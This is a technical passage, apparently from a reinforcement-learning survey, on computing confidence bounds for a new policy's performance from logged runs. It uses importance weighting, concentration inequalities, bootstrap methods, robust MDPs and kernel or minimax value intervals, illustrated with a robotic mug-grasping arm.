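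The next table assumes that at every step the old policy chooses between two commands with equal probability, and the new one chooses the first command 90% of the time.

| Random decisions per run | Largest weight | Effective sample size of 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 61,000 |
| 5 | 19 | 8,400 |
| 20 | 127,000 | 5 |
| 100 | 3 × 10²⁵ | below 1 |

Thomas shows how differently two 100-step problems can behave. Both use a gridworld, a small board on which a simulated agent moves from square to square. In one test, he used 500,000 runs of a random policy to evaluate a better one. About 70% of the weighted returns were close to 0, but the average of all the weighted returns matched the true value of 0.900 to three decimals. The better policy tended to reach the goal in few steps.

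In the other test, the evaluation policy stayed on one square for most of the run to collect rewards. A single sequence of moves made up half of its runs but had a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷ under the behaviour policy. That sequence supplied more than half of the expected value of the weighted return, yet it had essentially no chance of appearing in the 4 million runs that Thomas drew. The ordinary estimate therefore stayed far below the true value of 0.97, and a lower bound computed from those runs would be valid but nearly useless.

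### Four lower bounds from the same runs

Thomas and colleagues compared four inequalities on a version of mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. They generated 100,000 runs of at most 20 steps with a mediocre policy and used them to evaluate a slightly different policy. The average weighted return was 0.191.

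| Inequality | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues, with the upper tail cut off | 0.154 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Maurer and Pontil (empirical Bernstein) | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

Hoeffding's margin is proportional to b, here the largest value that a weighted return could take. The two negative results imply that b was about 1.5 billion, below the 10^9.4 (2.5 billion) stated in the paper's text. A ratio of less than 3 at each of 20 steps is enough to reach either number. The largest weighted return that occurred was only about 316.

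Maurer and Pontil's inequality uses the sample variance V as well as the range:

$$\rho\ge\bar X-\frac{7b\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}-\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The range is now divided by n instead of √n, which is a large improvement when b is huge. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* points out that because importance weights are non-negative and average 1, their average square cannot exceed their maximum. The number of runs required therefore grows in proportion to b instead of b². In the 20-step coin-flip example, a margin of 0.1 would take about 160 trillion runs with Hoeffding's inequality and about a billion with Maurer and Pontil's. A billion runs is still far too many for a robot. In the mountain-car test, the range term alone accounts for almost the entire margin of 129,703.

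Anderson's inequality uses the largest value observed instead of the largest possible one. With the weighted returns sorted from z₁ to zₙ and z₀ = 0, the bound is

$$\rho\ge z_n-\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}(z_{i+1}-z_i)\,\min\!\left\{1,\;\frac{i}{n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}\right\}.$$

As with the graded robot trials, this amounts to setting a small share of the highest scores to 0. With 100,000 runs, the share is 0.43%, or about 430 runs. The drop from 0.191 to 0.055 means those runs supplied about 70% of the average, so a method that discards them gives a loose bound.

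Thomas and colleagues keep these runs but limit how much each can contribute. They replace every weighted return X above a threshold c with c itself, so that Y = min(X, c), and apply Maurer and Pontil's inequality to the new values:

$$\rho\ge\bar Y-\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}-\sqrt{\frac{2V_Y\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Cutting off the tail cannot raise the mean, so the true mean of Y is at most ρ, and any valid lower bound on it is also a lower bound on ρ. This does not work for upper bounds, because ρ could exceed an upper bound on the mean of Y.

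Lowering the threshold reduces the problem of the large range, but setting it too low removes too much of the average. In the mountain-car test, the best threshold was around 100. The range term subtracts only about 0.009 there, compared with almost 130,000 when the threshold equals the full range.

The engineer cannot choose the threshold by trying several on the same runs and keeping the best result, because the inequality requires a threshold that does not depend on the data it uses. Thomas and colleagues therefore proceed as follows:

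1. Set aside one twentieth of the runs at random.
2. Use their mean and variance to predict the bound that each possible threshold would give on the remaining runs.
3. Keep the threshold with the highest predicted bound.
4. Compute the actual bound from the other nineteen twentieths.

In his dissertation, Thomas sets aside one fifth instead. He compares his bound with that of an earlier method by Bottou and colleagues, which uses the fifth-largest weight as its threshold and sets weights at or above it to 0. That method computes the threshold and the bound from the same runs, so its guarantee is only approximate. Its bound was still looser than Thomas's exact one in every gridworld experiment, even when both used the same kind of weights.

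The improvement over the older inequalities required almost no additional computation. The variance seems to require comparing every pair of runs, but it depends only on the sum of the values and the sum of their squares:

$$\sum_{i,j}(Y_i-Y_j)^2=2n\sum_iY_i^2-2\Big(\sum_iY_i\Big)^2.$$

A program can therefore compute the bound in linear time, with a single pass over the runs. Anderson's bound requires sorting them first, so the gain came from using the data better rather than from more computation.

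Unlike Anderson's, the new inequality can also combine logs from several old policies. Its general form gives each run its own threshold and weights the run by one over that threshold. An engineer could add direct trials of the new policy, whose returns never exceed 1, with a threshold of 1. Each trial would count a hundred times as much in the average as a logged run with a threshold of 100.

Even so, the bound requires a lot of data. Thomas and colleagues also tested it on a simulator trained on a large company's website data. In the simulator, a policy chooses between two classes of advertisement up to 20 times per visitor. The old policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one 0.086. The 95% lower bound for the new policy reached 0.077, just above the old policy's average, after 2 million runs, and 0.0803 after 5 million. Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22. The mug arm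 would need more than seven years to produce 2 million runs.

Shorter runs reduce this number. In a later test on another company's data, Thomas used 100,000 runs of at most 10 decisions each, 90% from the current policy and 10% from a random one. The 95% lower bound on the new policy's click rate was 0.00447, above the current policy's 0.00432.

### Per-decision and self-normalised weights

The ordinary method multiplies every reward in a run by the weight of the whole run, although later actions cannot affect earlier rewards. Per-decision weighting multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that step:

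$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}r_t\prod_{j=1}^{t}\frac{\pi_e(a_j\mid s_j)}{\pi_b(a_j\mid s_j)}.$$

The estimate remains unbiased and usually varies less. It does not help with the mug task as defined here, because the only reward comes at the end of a successful run, when the weight already includes every ratio. It could help if the arm earned a reward for each completed stage.

Per-decision weighting has a drawback for lower bounds. If some rewards are negative, a large weight can make the estimate extremely negative, and the inequalities have to allow for this. Thomas's remedy is to subtract the smallest possible reward from every reward before weighting, and add the known total back afterwards. He calls this normalised per-decision weighting. The gridworld test with 500,000 runs and a true value of 0.900 gave these results:

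| Weighting | Lowest value observed | Highest value observed | Lowest value allowed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run | about 0 | 68 | 0 |
| Per decision | 0.80 | 1.6 | −10⁵⁸ |
| Normalised per decision | 0.01 | 60 | 0 |

Plain per-decision weighting gave by far the most stable estimates, but their lowest possible value is so low that an exact lower bound is meaningless. The normalised version restores a minimum of 0 but loses most of the stability. It still helps when rewards are spread over a long run. In one such comparison, its mean squared error averaged one fifteenth that of whole-run weighting.

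Self-normalised weighting divides the weighted returns by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs:

$$\hat\rho=\frac{\sum_i w_iR_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

If returns lie between 0 and 1, so does the estimate, because a huge weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator. However, the estimate is biased. With a single run, the weight cancels, leaving an estimate of the old policy's performance. As runs accumulate, the estimate moves towards the new policy's performance.

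This bias is dangerous when the new policy is worse than the old one. In one gridworld test, the old policy's value was 0.97 and the new one's was 0.90. With few runs, a bootstrap bound based on self-normalised weights averaged above 0.90, so it failed much more often than the permitted 5%.

If the logging policy never takes some of the new policy's actions, more data cannot correct the resulting error. Suppose the new policy grasps the handle and the rim equally often, handle grasps always fail, rim grasps always succeed, and the log contains only rim grasps. The self-normalised estimate is 1, while the true success rate is 0.5. Whole-run weighting gives 0.5 in this case, and in general missing actions can make its estimate too low but not too high.

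The inequalities in the previous section do not apply to self-normalised estimates, because these are ratios of two sums instead of averages of independent scores. Kuzborskij and colleagues derived a valid finite-sample bound for the case of one decision per run. With probability at least 1 − 2e⁻ˣ over the draw of the log, for any x of at least 2,

$$\rho\ge B(\hat\rho-\varepsilon)-\sqrt{\frac{x}{2n}},$$

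where a negative value inside the brackets, or a negative result, counts as 0. The factor B, between 0 and 1, corrects for the bias, and ε grows when a few weights dominate. Calculating B and ε exactly can take time exponential in the number of actions. The researchers instead draw new actions from the old policy for each logged situation, recompute the weights, and repeat until the averages settle. The bound therefore uses more computation to get more from the same log.

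In a test with 10,000 logged decisions and an effective sample size of 655, their bound was considerably tighter than three alternatives at error rates of 10% or less, and it held in all 100 repetitions. They also used the bound with 5,000 logged decisions to choose among three candidate policies. It selected the best policy in all ten trials, for an average reward of 1.00. A bound with smoothed weights, which takes less computation, led to choices with an average reward of 0.71, and two other bounds were vacuous.

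The method could suit an arm that chooses one grasp from a list and then executes it with a fixed controller. But the proof assumes that exactly one action succeeds in each situation, whereas a mug usually allows several good grasps. The researchers left tasks with many decisions for future work.

### Deterministic policies, unknown probabilities and long runs

Many robot policies are deterministic, meaning they always produce the same command from the same observation. If the old and new policies are both deterministic and their commands differ even slightly at some step of every run, every weight is 0 and so is the lower bound, however many runs are logged.

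Adding random noise to the commands makes the weights usable, but only for very similar policies. Suppose both policies control m joints for T steps with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, and their intended commands differ by d at every joint and step. The average squared weight is then

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{mT\,d^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

For seven joints, 100 steps and a difference of a tenth of the noise, the average squared weight is e⁷, or about 1,100. A log of 100,000 runs is then as informative as about 90 trials of the new policy, which would take three hours to run. If the difference is a fifth of the noise, the average squared weight is about 10¹² and the log is useless. More noise would help, but it would also make the arm drop more mugs. The guarantee applies only to the noisy version of the new policy, so it no longer holds if an engineer turns the noise off afterwards.

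Importance weighting can work for nearly deterministic policies, but the new policy has to favour the actions that the old one already takes, as it might after a small update. Two of Thomas's gridworld policies were nearly deterministic in the same way, and the logs of one gave good estimates for the other over 100 steps.

The old policy's action probabilities may also be unknown, as when a person operated the arm by remote control. An engineer can fit a model of the operator's behaviour and use its probabilities instead, but the model's errors multiply from step to step. If the model overestimates each probability by 5%, the weight after 100 steps is too small by a factor of about 130. If it underestimates them by 5%, the weight is too large by a similar factor, and the lower bound may be false. When the old policy is a program, the engineer can avoid these errors by recording the probability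 of each action as the robot takes it.

Engineers can shorten the effective length of a run by limiting the number of random decisions. In his dissertation's mountain-car experiments, Thomas held each action for 20 of the original time steps, partly because the possible weights had caused numerical overflow without this change. For the mug arm, the old and new policies could share one controller, whose probabilities would cancel, and differ only in a few choices, such as the grasp and the direction of approach. With five such choices and the probabilities from the earlier table, 5,000 logged runs would be worth about 420 trials. Under this design, the new policy can differ from the old one only in those choices.

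### Recent alternatives for long runs

Work from 2025 and 2026 offers several ways to avoid multiplying ratios over a whole run, though most give weaker guarantees or apply to narrower tasks. The survey *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides methods for off-policy confidence intervals into four groups: fitting a model of the task, fitting a function that predicts future rewards, using importance weights, and combining such a function with weights (doubly robust methods). Fitted models and functions can handle long runs, but they introduce errors that may be undetectable from the logged returns alone.

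*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a result by Kallus and Uehara that the lowest achievable large-sample variance can grow polynomially, rather than exponentially, with the length of a run. Reaching that limit requires estimates of the weights and future rewards whose errors shrink fast enough as data accumulate. The result supports approximate intervals for large samples, whereas the 2015 inequality holds at any sample size. For a guaranteed lower bound, the survey still presents the truncated inequality, which requires non-negative scores and an independently chosen threshold.

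*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) weights short segments of k steps instead of complete runs. In the coin-flip example, a ten-step segment has a weight of at most 1,024, compared with about 10³⁰ for 100 steps. Longer segments make the weights harder to estimate. The method produces an interval for the return of a single future run rather than a bound on the average return. Its off-policy coverage guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite data, and errors in the estimated weights and return distribution reduce the guaranteed coverage.

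*Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes high-confidence off-policy evaluation as "relatively underdeveloped" and generates new runs from a fitted model. It covers only tasks whose states fit in a table, so it does not apply to a policy that acts directly on camera images.

*PERRY* (2025) proposes two ways to compute off-policy confidence intervals from real and synthetic data together. Badithela and colleagues also combine real and simulated trials, but they run the policy being evaluated in their real trials, so they need no importance weights. For an arm that makes hundreds of random decisions per run, a few dozen such trials can be more informative than a very large log, provided that the new policy is safe to run.

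## Using more computation to get tighter bounds from logs

Computing the truncated inequality takes a single pass over the log, but it needs more runs than most robots produce. Extra computation can raise the lower bound without extra runs. An engineer can resample the log thousands of times to see how much the estimate varies, or search all the explanations consistent with the data for the one in which the new policy does worst.

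### Resampling the log

The bootstrap works with any off-policy estimate. For a log of 500 runs and 95% confidence, it has four steps:

1. Draw 500 runs at random from the log, with replacement, so that some runs appear several times and others not at all.
2. Estimate the new policy's expected return from the drawn runs.
3. Repeat both steps 2,000 times.
4. Sort the 2,000 estimates and report the 100th lowest, since 100 is 5% of 2,000.

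In the grasping example, 500 logged runs gave an estimate of 0.86 for the new policy. The bootstrap gives tighter bounds than Hoeffding's inequality on the same runs:

| Method | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding, whole-run weights | 0.76 |
| Bootstrap, whole-run weights | 0.80 |
| Bootstrap, self-normalised weights | 0.83 |

Self-normalised weights make the estimate vary less between resamples, because a resample with unusually many handle grasps raises both the weighted returns and the sum of the weights.

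The confidence level is approximate, and guaranteed only in the limit of a very large log, because the bootstrap treats the log as if it contained every kind of run in the right proportion. If one run in 100 ends with a jammed gripper and a large penalty, a log of 50 runs has a 60% chance of containing no such run, and then no resample contains one either.

The problem is clearest when logs are very small. With two logged runs, a quarter of the resamples consist of the worse run drawn twice, so a bound with a stated error rate of 5% equals the estimate from that run. If each run's estimate is equally likely to fall above or below the true value, both fall above it, and the bound fails, in 25% of experiments.

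### What approximate bounds save

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) compares three bounds for testing whether a new policy is at least as good as the current one: the exact truncated inequality, Student's t-test and a refined bootstrap called BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated). The long upper tail of weighted returns makes the t-test's lower bound too cautious, and BCa corrects for this. It measures the skew by leaving out each value in turn, then adjusts which percentile of the sorted list it uses as the bound. For 20 values as skewed as the artificial distribution in the paper's tests, it would use roughly the 8th percentile instead of the 5th.

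The error rates on that distribution resembled those from Thomas's dissertation, with BCa around 5% and no errors from the exact bound.

A program then used the bounds to improve policies. It chose a candidate policy using one fifth of the logged runs and tested it once on the rest. It adopted the candidate only if the candidate's 95% lower bound was at least the current policy's estimated performance. On the mountain-car task, the exact bound never led to a change with 50 runs, but it did with 900. When the program repeated the cycle of collecting runs and testing candidates, the BCa bound allowed improvements after as few as 50 runs.

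All three bounds kept the rate of accepting bad policies acceptably low. It was zero on a gridworld and an advertising task, and below 0.6% on mountain car. These rates are good evidence that the decisions were reliable but weaker evidence that the bounds were, because a bound that is too high doesn't cause a wrong decision when the new policy really is better.

In the experiments, extra computation also replaced some of the data that the exact method needed. With few runs, the search tended to pick policies that looked good only on the runs used to choose them, so Thomas and colleagues limited the candidates to mixtures of the old policy and a new one. They chose the new policy's share by splitting the training runs into up to 20 parts and repeating the search with each part left out. This reduced the number of runs that the exact bound needed on mountain car from 900 to 400.

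Combining that search with BCa took a lot of computation, because each candidate policy needed its own 2,000 resamples. Ideally, the program would have looked for a better policy after every run, but to limit computing time it did so only after every 50 to 500 runs, depending on the task.

Thomas and colleagues defend approximate bounds by pointing out that exact bounds also rest on a doubtful assumption, that the task does not change over time. If the mug arm's finger pads wear down, last month's log is not representative of next month's runs, whichever bound the engineer uses. Exact bounds should therefore not be treated as certain, but the approximation is still not harmless, because its error can add to the error from a changing task.

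### Resampling with a model of the task

Hanna and colleagues kept the bootstrap but changed how the new policy's average return is estimated from each resampled log. In their model-based variant, a program fits a model of how each action changes the state, simulates the new policy in that model and averages the returns. For the grasping example, the model consists of two success rates, 0.9 for the handle and 0.5 for the rim, and the lower bound is again about 0.83.

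A model's advantage over importance weights appears in longer runs, because the model can combine pieces of different runs. In the coin-flip example, only one logged run in a million contained the first command at all 20 steps, but about half the runs contained it at any given step. If the arm passes through the same states regardless of earlier commands, 100 runs supply about 50 examples of each transition the model has to learn.

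A model can also be wrong for two reasons. First, the log may contain no example of some action in some state, so the engineer has to assume what happens there. More data can fix this. Second, the type of model may be unable to represent the real motion, however much data it receives. The bootstrap does not reveal this second error, because all 2,000 models share it.

The weighted doubly robust variant protects against a wrong model by using the log to correct its predictions. Let v̂(s) be the return that the model predicts from state s under the new policy, and q̂(s, a) the return it predicts after action a in that state. For n runs, the estimate is

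$$\hat\rho=\frac1n\sum_{i}\hat v(s_1^i)+\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\gamma^{t-1}w_t^i\Big[r_t^i+\gamma\hat v(s_{t+1}^i)-\hat q(s_t^i,a_t^i)\Big],$$

where w is run i's importance weight up to step t, divided by the sum of all runs' weights up to that step. The first term is the model's own prediction. Each bracket compares what happened at one logged step with what the model predicted. If the model is accurate, the brackets are small, and even large weights add little noise. If it is inaccurate, the brackets correct it, and the estimate still approaches the true value as the log grows.

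The model-based variant has to fit a new model to each of the 2,000 resamples, because the bootstrap measures the variation between the models. If one fit takes ten minutes, 2,000 take about two weeks on a single machine. Fitting a model and solving for its predicted returns each time would have taken a lot of computation, so for the doubly robust variant Hanna and colleagues fitted one model to the whole log and reused its predictions in every resample. The shortcut is reasonable because the resampled corrections still vary and compensate for the model's errors.

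### The 2017 experiments

Hanna and colleagues computed 95% lower bounds with 2,000 resamples on two simulated tasks and compared them with BCa bounds based on importance weights alone. They calculated the true values from a million runs of each new policy.

| | Mountain Car | CliffWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Task | drive an underpowered car up a hill within 100 steps | steer a point around cliffs to a goal |
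| Old policy | random actions | the new policy with more noise |
| New policy | reaches the top in about 35 steps | a hand-written controller with some noise |
| Model | table of observed transitions | linear regression, or a polynomial of the wrong form |
| Repetitions for each log size | 400 | 100 |

Both variants generally needed fewer runs than the older methods to get close to the true value. The averages exclude bounds that exceeded the true value, because including them could make a method look tighter when it had only failed more often.

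On Mountain Car, the two variants gave similar bounds, which failed well under 5% of the time except with extremely small logs. With only two runs, the failure rate of every method could exceed 5%. In the model, the car stays put after any action missing from the log. This made the new policy look worse than it was, and with few runs the older bound from self-normalised per-decision weights was tighter. Both new variants became tighter than the older bound as the log grew.

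On CliffWorld, the correct model type was linear. The polynomial model used the square and cube of each state variable but left out the variable itself, so it could not represent the motion. The model-based bound quickly settled too low, and more runs did not raise it. A bound that is too low is still safe, but a different wrong model could have given a bound above the true value. The doubly robust bound with the polynomial model was at first looser than the one from importance weights alone, and became tighter only with a larger log.

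An engineer might hope to calculate the largest possible model error and subtract it from the bound. Hanna and colleagues derived such a limit:

$$|\hat\rho-\rho|\le 2\sqrt2\,G\,\sqrt{\mathrm{E}\!\left[w\,\ln\frac{p(\text{run})}{\hat p(\text{run})}\right]}.$$

Here G is the largest possible return, w is the importance weight of a logged run, and p and p̂ are the run's probabilities under the new policy in the real task and in the model. The expectation is over runs of the old policy.

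Suppose the mug arm fails only when the mug slips, and the model estimates the chance of a slip at 0.10% per step when it is really 0.15%. Over 100 steps, the model overestimates the success rate by 0.04, but the formula allows for an error of 0.28. Subtracting 0.28 would erase the entire gain from using the model. The limit is loose partly because it assumes any mismatch could reduce the return by its largest possible value.

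Hanna and colleagues use the formula as a guide instead. It implies that a model is trustworthy if its prediction errors are small on the steps the new policy would take. An engineer can check this by holding back part of the log and applying the importance weights to the model's errors on it.

They recommend the doubly robust variant when the model's quality is unknown, and importance weights alone when the model predicts held-out runs badly. They prefer exact bounds when safety must be strictly guaranteed and enough data are available. With few runs, the doubly robust estimate, like other self-normalised estimates, is biased towards the old policy's performance. This does little harm if the engineer only wants to know whether the new policy beats the old one, because the bound stays below the old policy's performance.

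Only the model-based variant can be used when the policy is deterministic or the logs' action probabilities are unknown. Both conditions are common in robotics, where complex motion and contact also make models hard to learn. Nearly a decade later, *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* still covers only tasks whose states fit in a table. The video world models now used in robotics could in principle serve as the model, but few laboratories could afford to train one 2,000 times.

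### The worst return that the data allow

The optimisation route finds the new policy's lowest expected return across all models of the task that are consistent with the log, without resampling. If this set of models contains the true model with 95% probability over repeated logs, the lowest return is a valid 95% lower bound. An MDP whose transition probabilities are known only to lie within such a set is called a robust MDP.

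The shape of the set determines how tight the bound is and how much computation it takes. Suppose the mug task has two states, grasping and releasing, and the arm must succeed in both. Stickier finger pads make grasping more reliable but releasing less so. From the log, we know only that the stickiness x is between −0.1 and 0.1. The success rates are 0.85 + x for grasping and 0.85 − x for releasing.

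A joint set respects the connection between the two states. The success rate for the whole task is

$$(0.85+x)(0.85-x)=0.7225-x^2,$$

and its lowest value is about 0.71, at either end of the range.

A rectangular set allows a different worst case in each state. The success rate can be 75% for grasping, as if the pads were slippery, and 75% for releasing, as if they were sticky. The bound falls to 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.56, although no single pair of pads could produce that result.

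The rectangular set is easier because a program can work backwards through the task, finding the worst case for releasing and then using that value to find the worst case for grasping. With 1,000 states, it solves 1,000 small problems in each pass. With a joint set, the worst choice in one state depends on the choices in all the others. Finding the worst case is easy with a single unknown but NP-hard for general joint sets. The founding papers on robust MDPs, by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui in 2005, therefore use rectangular sets.

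Rectangular sets give looser bounds than joint sets even when the states are unrelated. Suppose a task has ten separate stages and the log records 950 successes in 1,000 attempts at each. The estimated success rate for the whole task is 0.60. Using normal approximations, a rectangular 95% set gives a lower bound of 0.50 because it allows all ten stages to be at their lower limits at once. A joint 95% set that limits the total squared error across the stages gives 0.54.

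Hanna and colleagues cite a lower bound by Chow and co-authors that uses robust optimisation in this way. The bound requires a limit on the error of every transition probability and applies only to tasks with discrete states. An engineer cannot list the transitions for an arm with continuous joint angles, and newer methods search over value functions instead.

### Kernel Bellman bounds

An action-value function Q(s, a) gives the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the new policy from then on. Its average over the starting situations is the expected return ρ. The true Q satisfies the Bellman equation: the value of an action equals the expected reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Each logged step therefore provides a test of any candidate Q through its residual,

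$$e=r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')-Q(s,a),$$

where s′ is the logged next state and a′ is an action drawn from the new policy. For the true Q, the residuals average zero. No importance weights appear, so the engineer does not need the old policy's action probabilities.

Minimizing the sum of squared residuals would not work, because the squares include random variation in outcomes as well as error in Q. If a grasp succeeds half the time, its true value is 0.5, and the residual is 0.5 after a success and −0.5 after a failure. The squares average 0.25 even though Q is exactly right.

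Feng, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics*, avoid this by multiplying the residuals of pairs of steps:

$$L(Q)=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}e_i\,k(x_i,x_j)\,e_j.$$

The kernel k measures how similar two logged state-action pairs x are, and n is the number of logged steps. If Q is too high in some region, neighbouring steps there tend to have residuals of the same sign, so their products add up. For the true Q, the residual at one step does not predict the residual at another, so the products tend to cancel. The products that pair a step with itself do not cancel, but they make up a smaller share of all pairs as the log grows.

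A concentration inequality gives a threshold λ that the loss of the true Q exceeds with probability at most δ. The lower bound comes from the optimisation problem

$$\min_{Q\in\mathcal F}\;\text{average of }Q\text{ over starting situations}\quad\text{subject to}\quad L(Q)\le\lambda,$$

with a small deduction if the average itself comes from sampling. Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives an upper bound.

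The bound is valid only if the function class F contains the true Q. Feng and colleagues use smooth functions with a limit on how sharply they can vary. Within this class, the optimization problem has a linear objective and two convex quadratic constraints, so standard software finds the exact optimum. The problem has one more unknown than the log has steps, and computing time grows with the cube of the number of unknowns. Feng and colleagues reduce this time by approximating Q with a small number of features and searching only over the features' coefficients.

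Feng and colleagues tested the method on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and moving a puck up a hill, typically with 20 logged runs and ten features. At 90% confidence, the intervals contained the true value and narrowed as the log grew. Making the old policy more random hardly changed the intervals' width. Using fewer features also narrowed them, but they warn that this increases the risk of excluding the true Q.

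The method can also check an existing value function. If the function's loss exceeds the threshold, a similar optimisation finds the smallest correction that brings the function into the allowed set.

### Why the function class cannot be left out

Feng, Tang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Non-asymptotic Confidence Intervals of Off-policy Evaluation* that without a restricted function class, the bounds are infinite unless the log covers almost every starting state. For example, if the mug never stood at the left edge of the table in the log, a candidate Q can take any value there without changing any residual. With continuous positions, almost every future starting state is missing from the log.

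If every function in the chosen class has a loss above the threshold, the engineer can reject the class, with at most a 5% chance of rejecting a class that contains the true Q. Passing this test is only weak evidence that the class contains the true Q, and the data cannot confirm it, because many functions can fit the logged steps equally well and still be wrong elsewhere.

The 2021 method also uses the log more efficiently. With 1,000 steps and 90% confidence, the 2020 threshold is about 0.11 times the largest possible squared residual, while the 2021 threshold is about 0.006 times that value. The 2021 threshold shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of steps, rather than to its square root as in the 2020 method. The researchers report that their final bound is an order of magnitude tighter and takes less computation.

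Part of the saving in computation comes from searching over weights for the logged steps, as Feng and colleagues do, rather than for the worst value function. Any choice of weights gives a valid bound, so stopping early makes the result looser but still valid. A search for the worst value function that stops early may miss the true minimum and report a lower bound that is too high.

Their guarantee holds even if several unknown policies produced the log and consecutive steps depend on one another. It requires only that each reward and next state come from the same unchanging task. The bound can therefore use every step, so 50 runs of the mug task provide 5,000 data points, compared with 50 for the truncated inequality. But this requirement is too weak to guarantee a narrow interval. A log with one step repeated 5,000 times would satisfy it but provide almost no information about the policy.

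### CoinDICE

*CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) also avoids multiplying ratios over a whole run. It estimates how often the new policy would visit each state-action pair, relative to how often that pair appears in the log. In the coin-flip example, the new policy takes the first command twice as often as the old one. If both policies pass through the same states, the ratio for that command is 2 at every step, however long the run is.

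These ratios are unknown, so the program solves for ones that are consistent with the logged transitions. To get a confidence interval, it also reweights the logged steps in the least favourable direction, within a limit set by the confidence level. This requires solving one optimisation problem for the lower bound and another for the upper, whereas the bootstrap would require solving thousands.

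The reweighting is easiest to follow on direct trials. With 45 successes in 50 trials, each trial starts with a share of 0.020. One version of the method, set for a one-sided 95% bound, raises the share of each failure to 0.034 and lowers that of each success to 0.018. This lowers the weighted success rate from 0.90 to 0.83, which is the method's bound and matches the one from a normal approximation. The exact Clopper-Pearson bound was 0.80, so this fast method's guarantee is only approximate.

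For logs, the guarantee requires independent steps (or a task where the effect of earlier steps fades quickly), a unique solution and features that can represent the true Q. Even then, coverage reaches the stated level only as the log grows without limit. Dai and colleagues also derive a correction for finite logs, but it is very conservative. The limit on reweighting is 3.84 for an ordinary 95% interval. With 1,000 logged steps and two function classes of modest flexibility (VC dimension 10 each), the correction would raise this limit to more than 5,000. They used the uncorrected version in their experiments.

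Each experiment covered 200 random logs. On a choice between two actions, CoinDICE had accurate coverage and especially narrow intervals. The t-test and the bootstrap also had roughly the right coverage, though they did worse with little data. CoinDICE's advantage was larger on two discrete tasks with logged runs of 100 and 500 steps, where the competing methods relied on importance weights.

The test closest to robotics was Reacher, a simulated arm, with 25 logged runs of 100 steps. CoinDICE's coverage fell below the intended level but was still more accurate than the competing methods' coverage. Dai and colleagues suspect that the optimisation did not reach the optimum. They also measured coverage against the median estimate of many neural networks trained on the logged data. This comparison would miss an error shared by all the networks, so the experiment does not establish how often the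 interval contained the arm's true return.

### Minimax value intervals

Kernel Bellman bounds fail if the class of value functions is wrong. Jiang and Huang (2020), in *Minimax Value Interval for Off-Policy Evaluation and Policy Optimization*, add a second class, containing candidate visit ratios w, and combine both in one expression:

$$L(w,q)=q(\text{start})+\mathrm{E}\big[w(s,a)\,\big(r+\gamma\,q(s',a')-q(s,a)\big)\big].$$

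The expectation is over the logged steps. If q is the true value function, the second term is zero for any w. If w is the true ratio, the second term exactly corrects the error in q. The expression equals the policy's true return in both cases.

In the grasping example, suppose the true success rates are 0.9 for the handle and 0.5 for the rim, so the new policy succeeds 86% of the time. If q wrongly estimates the handle's rate as 0.8, its prediction for the policy is 0.77. With the correct ratios of 1.8 and 0.2, the second term adds 0.09, which gives the correct 0.86. If both ratios are wrongly set to 1, the term adds only 0.05, which gives 0.82.

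The program searches both classes to get an interval. For each w, it finds the q that gives the lowest value, then keeps the w for which this lowest value is highest. Reversing the two searches gives the other end. When both classes are convex, the smaller result is the lower bound, and the interval is valid if at least one class contains the true function. The interval's width shows how far the other class is from containing its true function.

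This protection is weaker when the log lacks some of the new policy's actions. The true ratio then does not exist, and the interval depends entirely on the class of value functions.

Jiang and Huang's main derivation ignores sampling error by treating the log as infinitely large. They tested the method on CartPole, a simulated task in which a cart balances a pole. With small logs, the intervals were too narrow and often missed the true value. The optimisation accounted for errors in the function classes but not for the randomness of the data, so they then bootstrapped the intervals, resampling the log and repeating the optimisation each time. All the resulting intervals contained the true value, and the increase in width was moderate, especially with large logs.

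*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) nevertheless describes these intervals as valid for finite samples. Jiang and Huang describe a correction that could provide this validity, but say it is typically too loose for practical use. The 2026 overview also treats a narrow interval above the old policy's performance as a sign that the new policy is safe to deploy. With any of these methods, however, a function class that is too small also produces narrow intervals, so an engineer should at least check that the interval stays above the old policy's performance when the class is enlarged.

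## Bounding a policy from demonstrations when the reward is unknown

When a person guides the mug arm through its task, the recording contains only states and actions. An engineer can train a policy to imitate the recording but has no scores from which to bound the policy's return.

When the reward is unknown, a performance bound limits how far the policy falls short of the best one. A bound that covers every reward function the demonstrator might have had in mind takes little computation but thousands of demonstrations. If the bound covers only the likely reward functions, a single demonstration can be enough, but computing the bound requires solving the task thousands of times.

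### Policy loss and the scale of the reward

The policy loss of an evaluation policy π under a reward function R is

$$\text{loss}(\pi,R)=V^*_R-V^{\pi}_R,$$

where the first term is the expected return of the best policy and the second is that of π, both under R. The loss is never negative, and the engineer now wants an upper bound instead of a lower one.

Suppose the arm can carry the mug to the rack by two routes. The short route takes 4 seconds, 2 of them above an open laptop. The long route takes 6 seconds and avoids the laptop. Each second adds a penalty of a, and each second above the laptop adds a further b. The total penalty is 4a + 2b for the short route and 6a for the long one, so the long route is better whenever b exceeds a.

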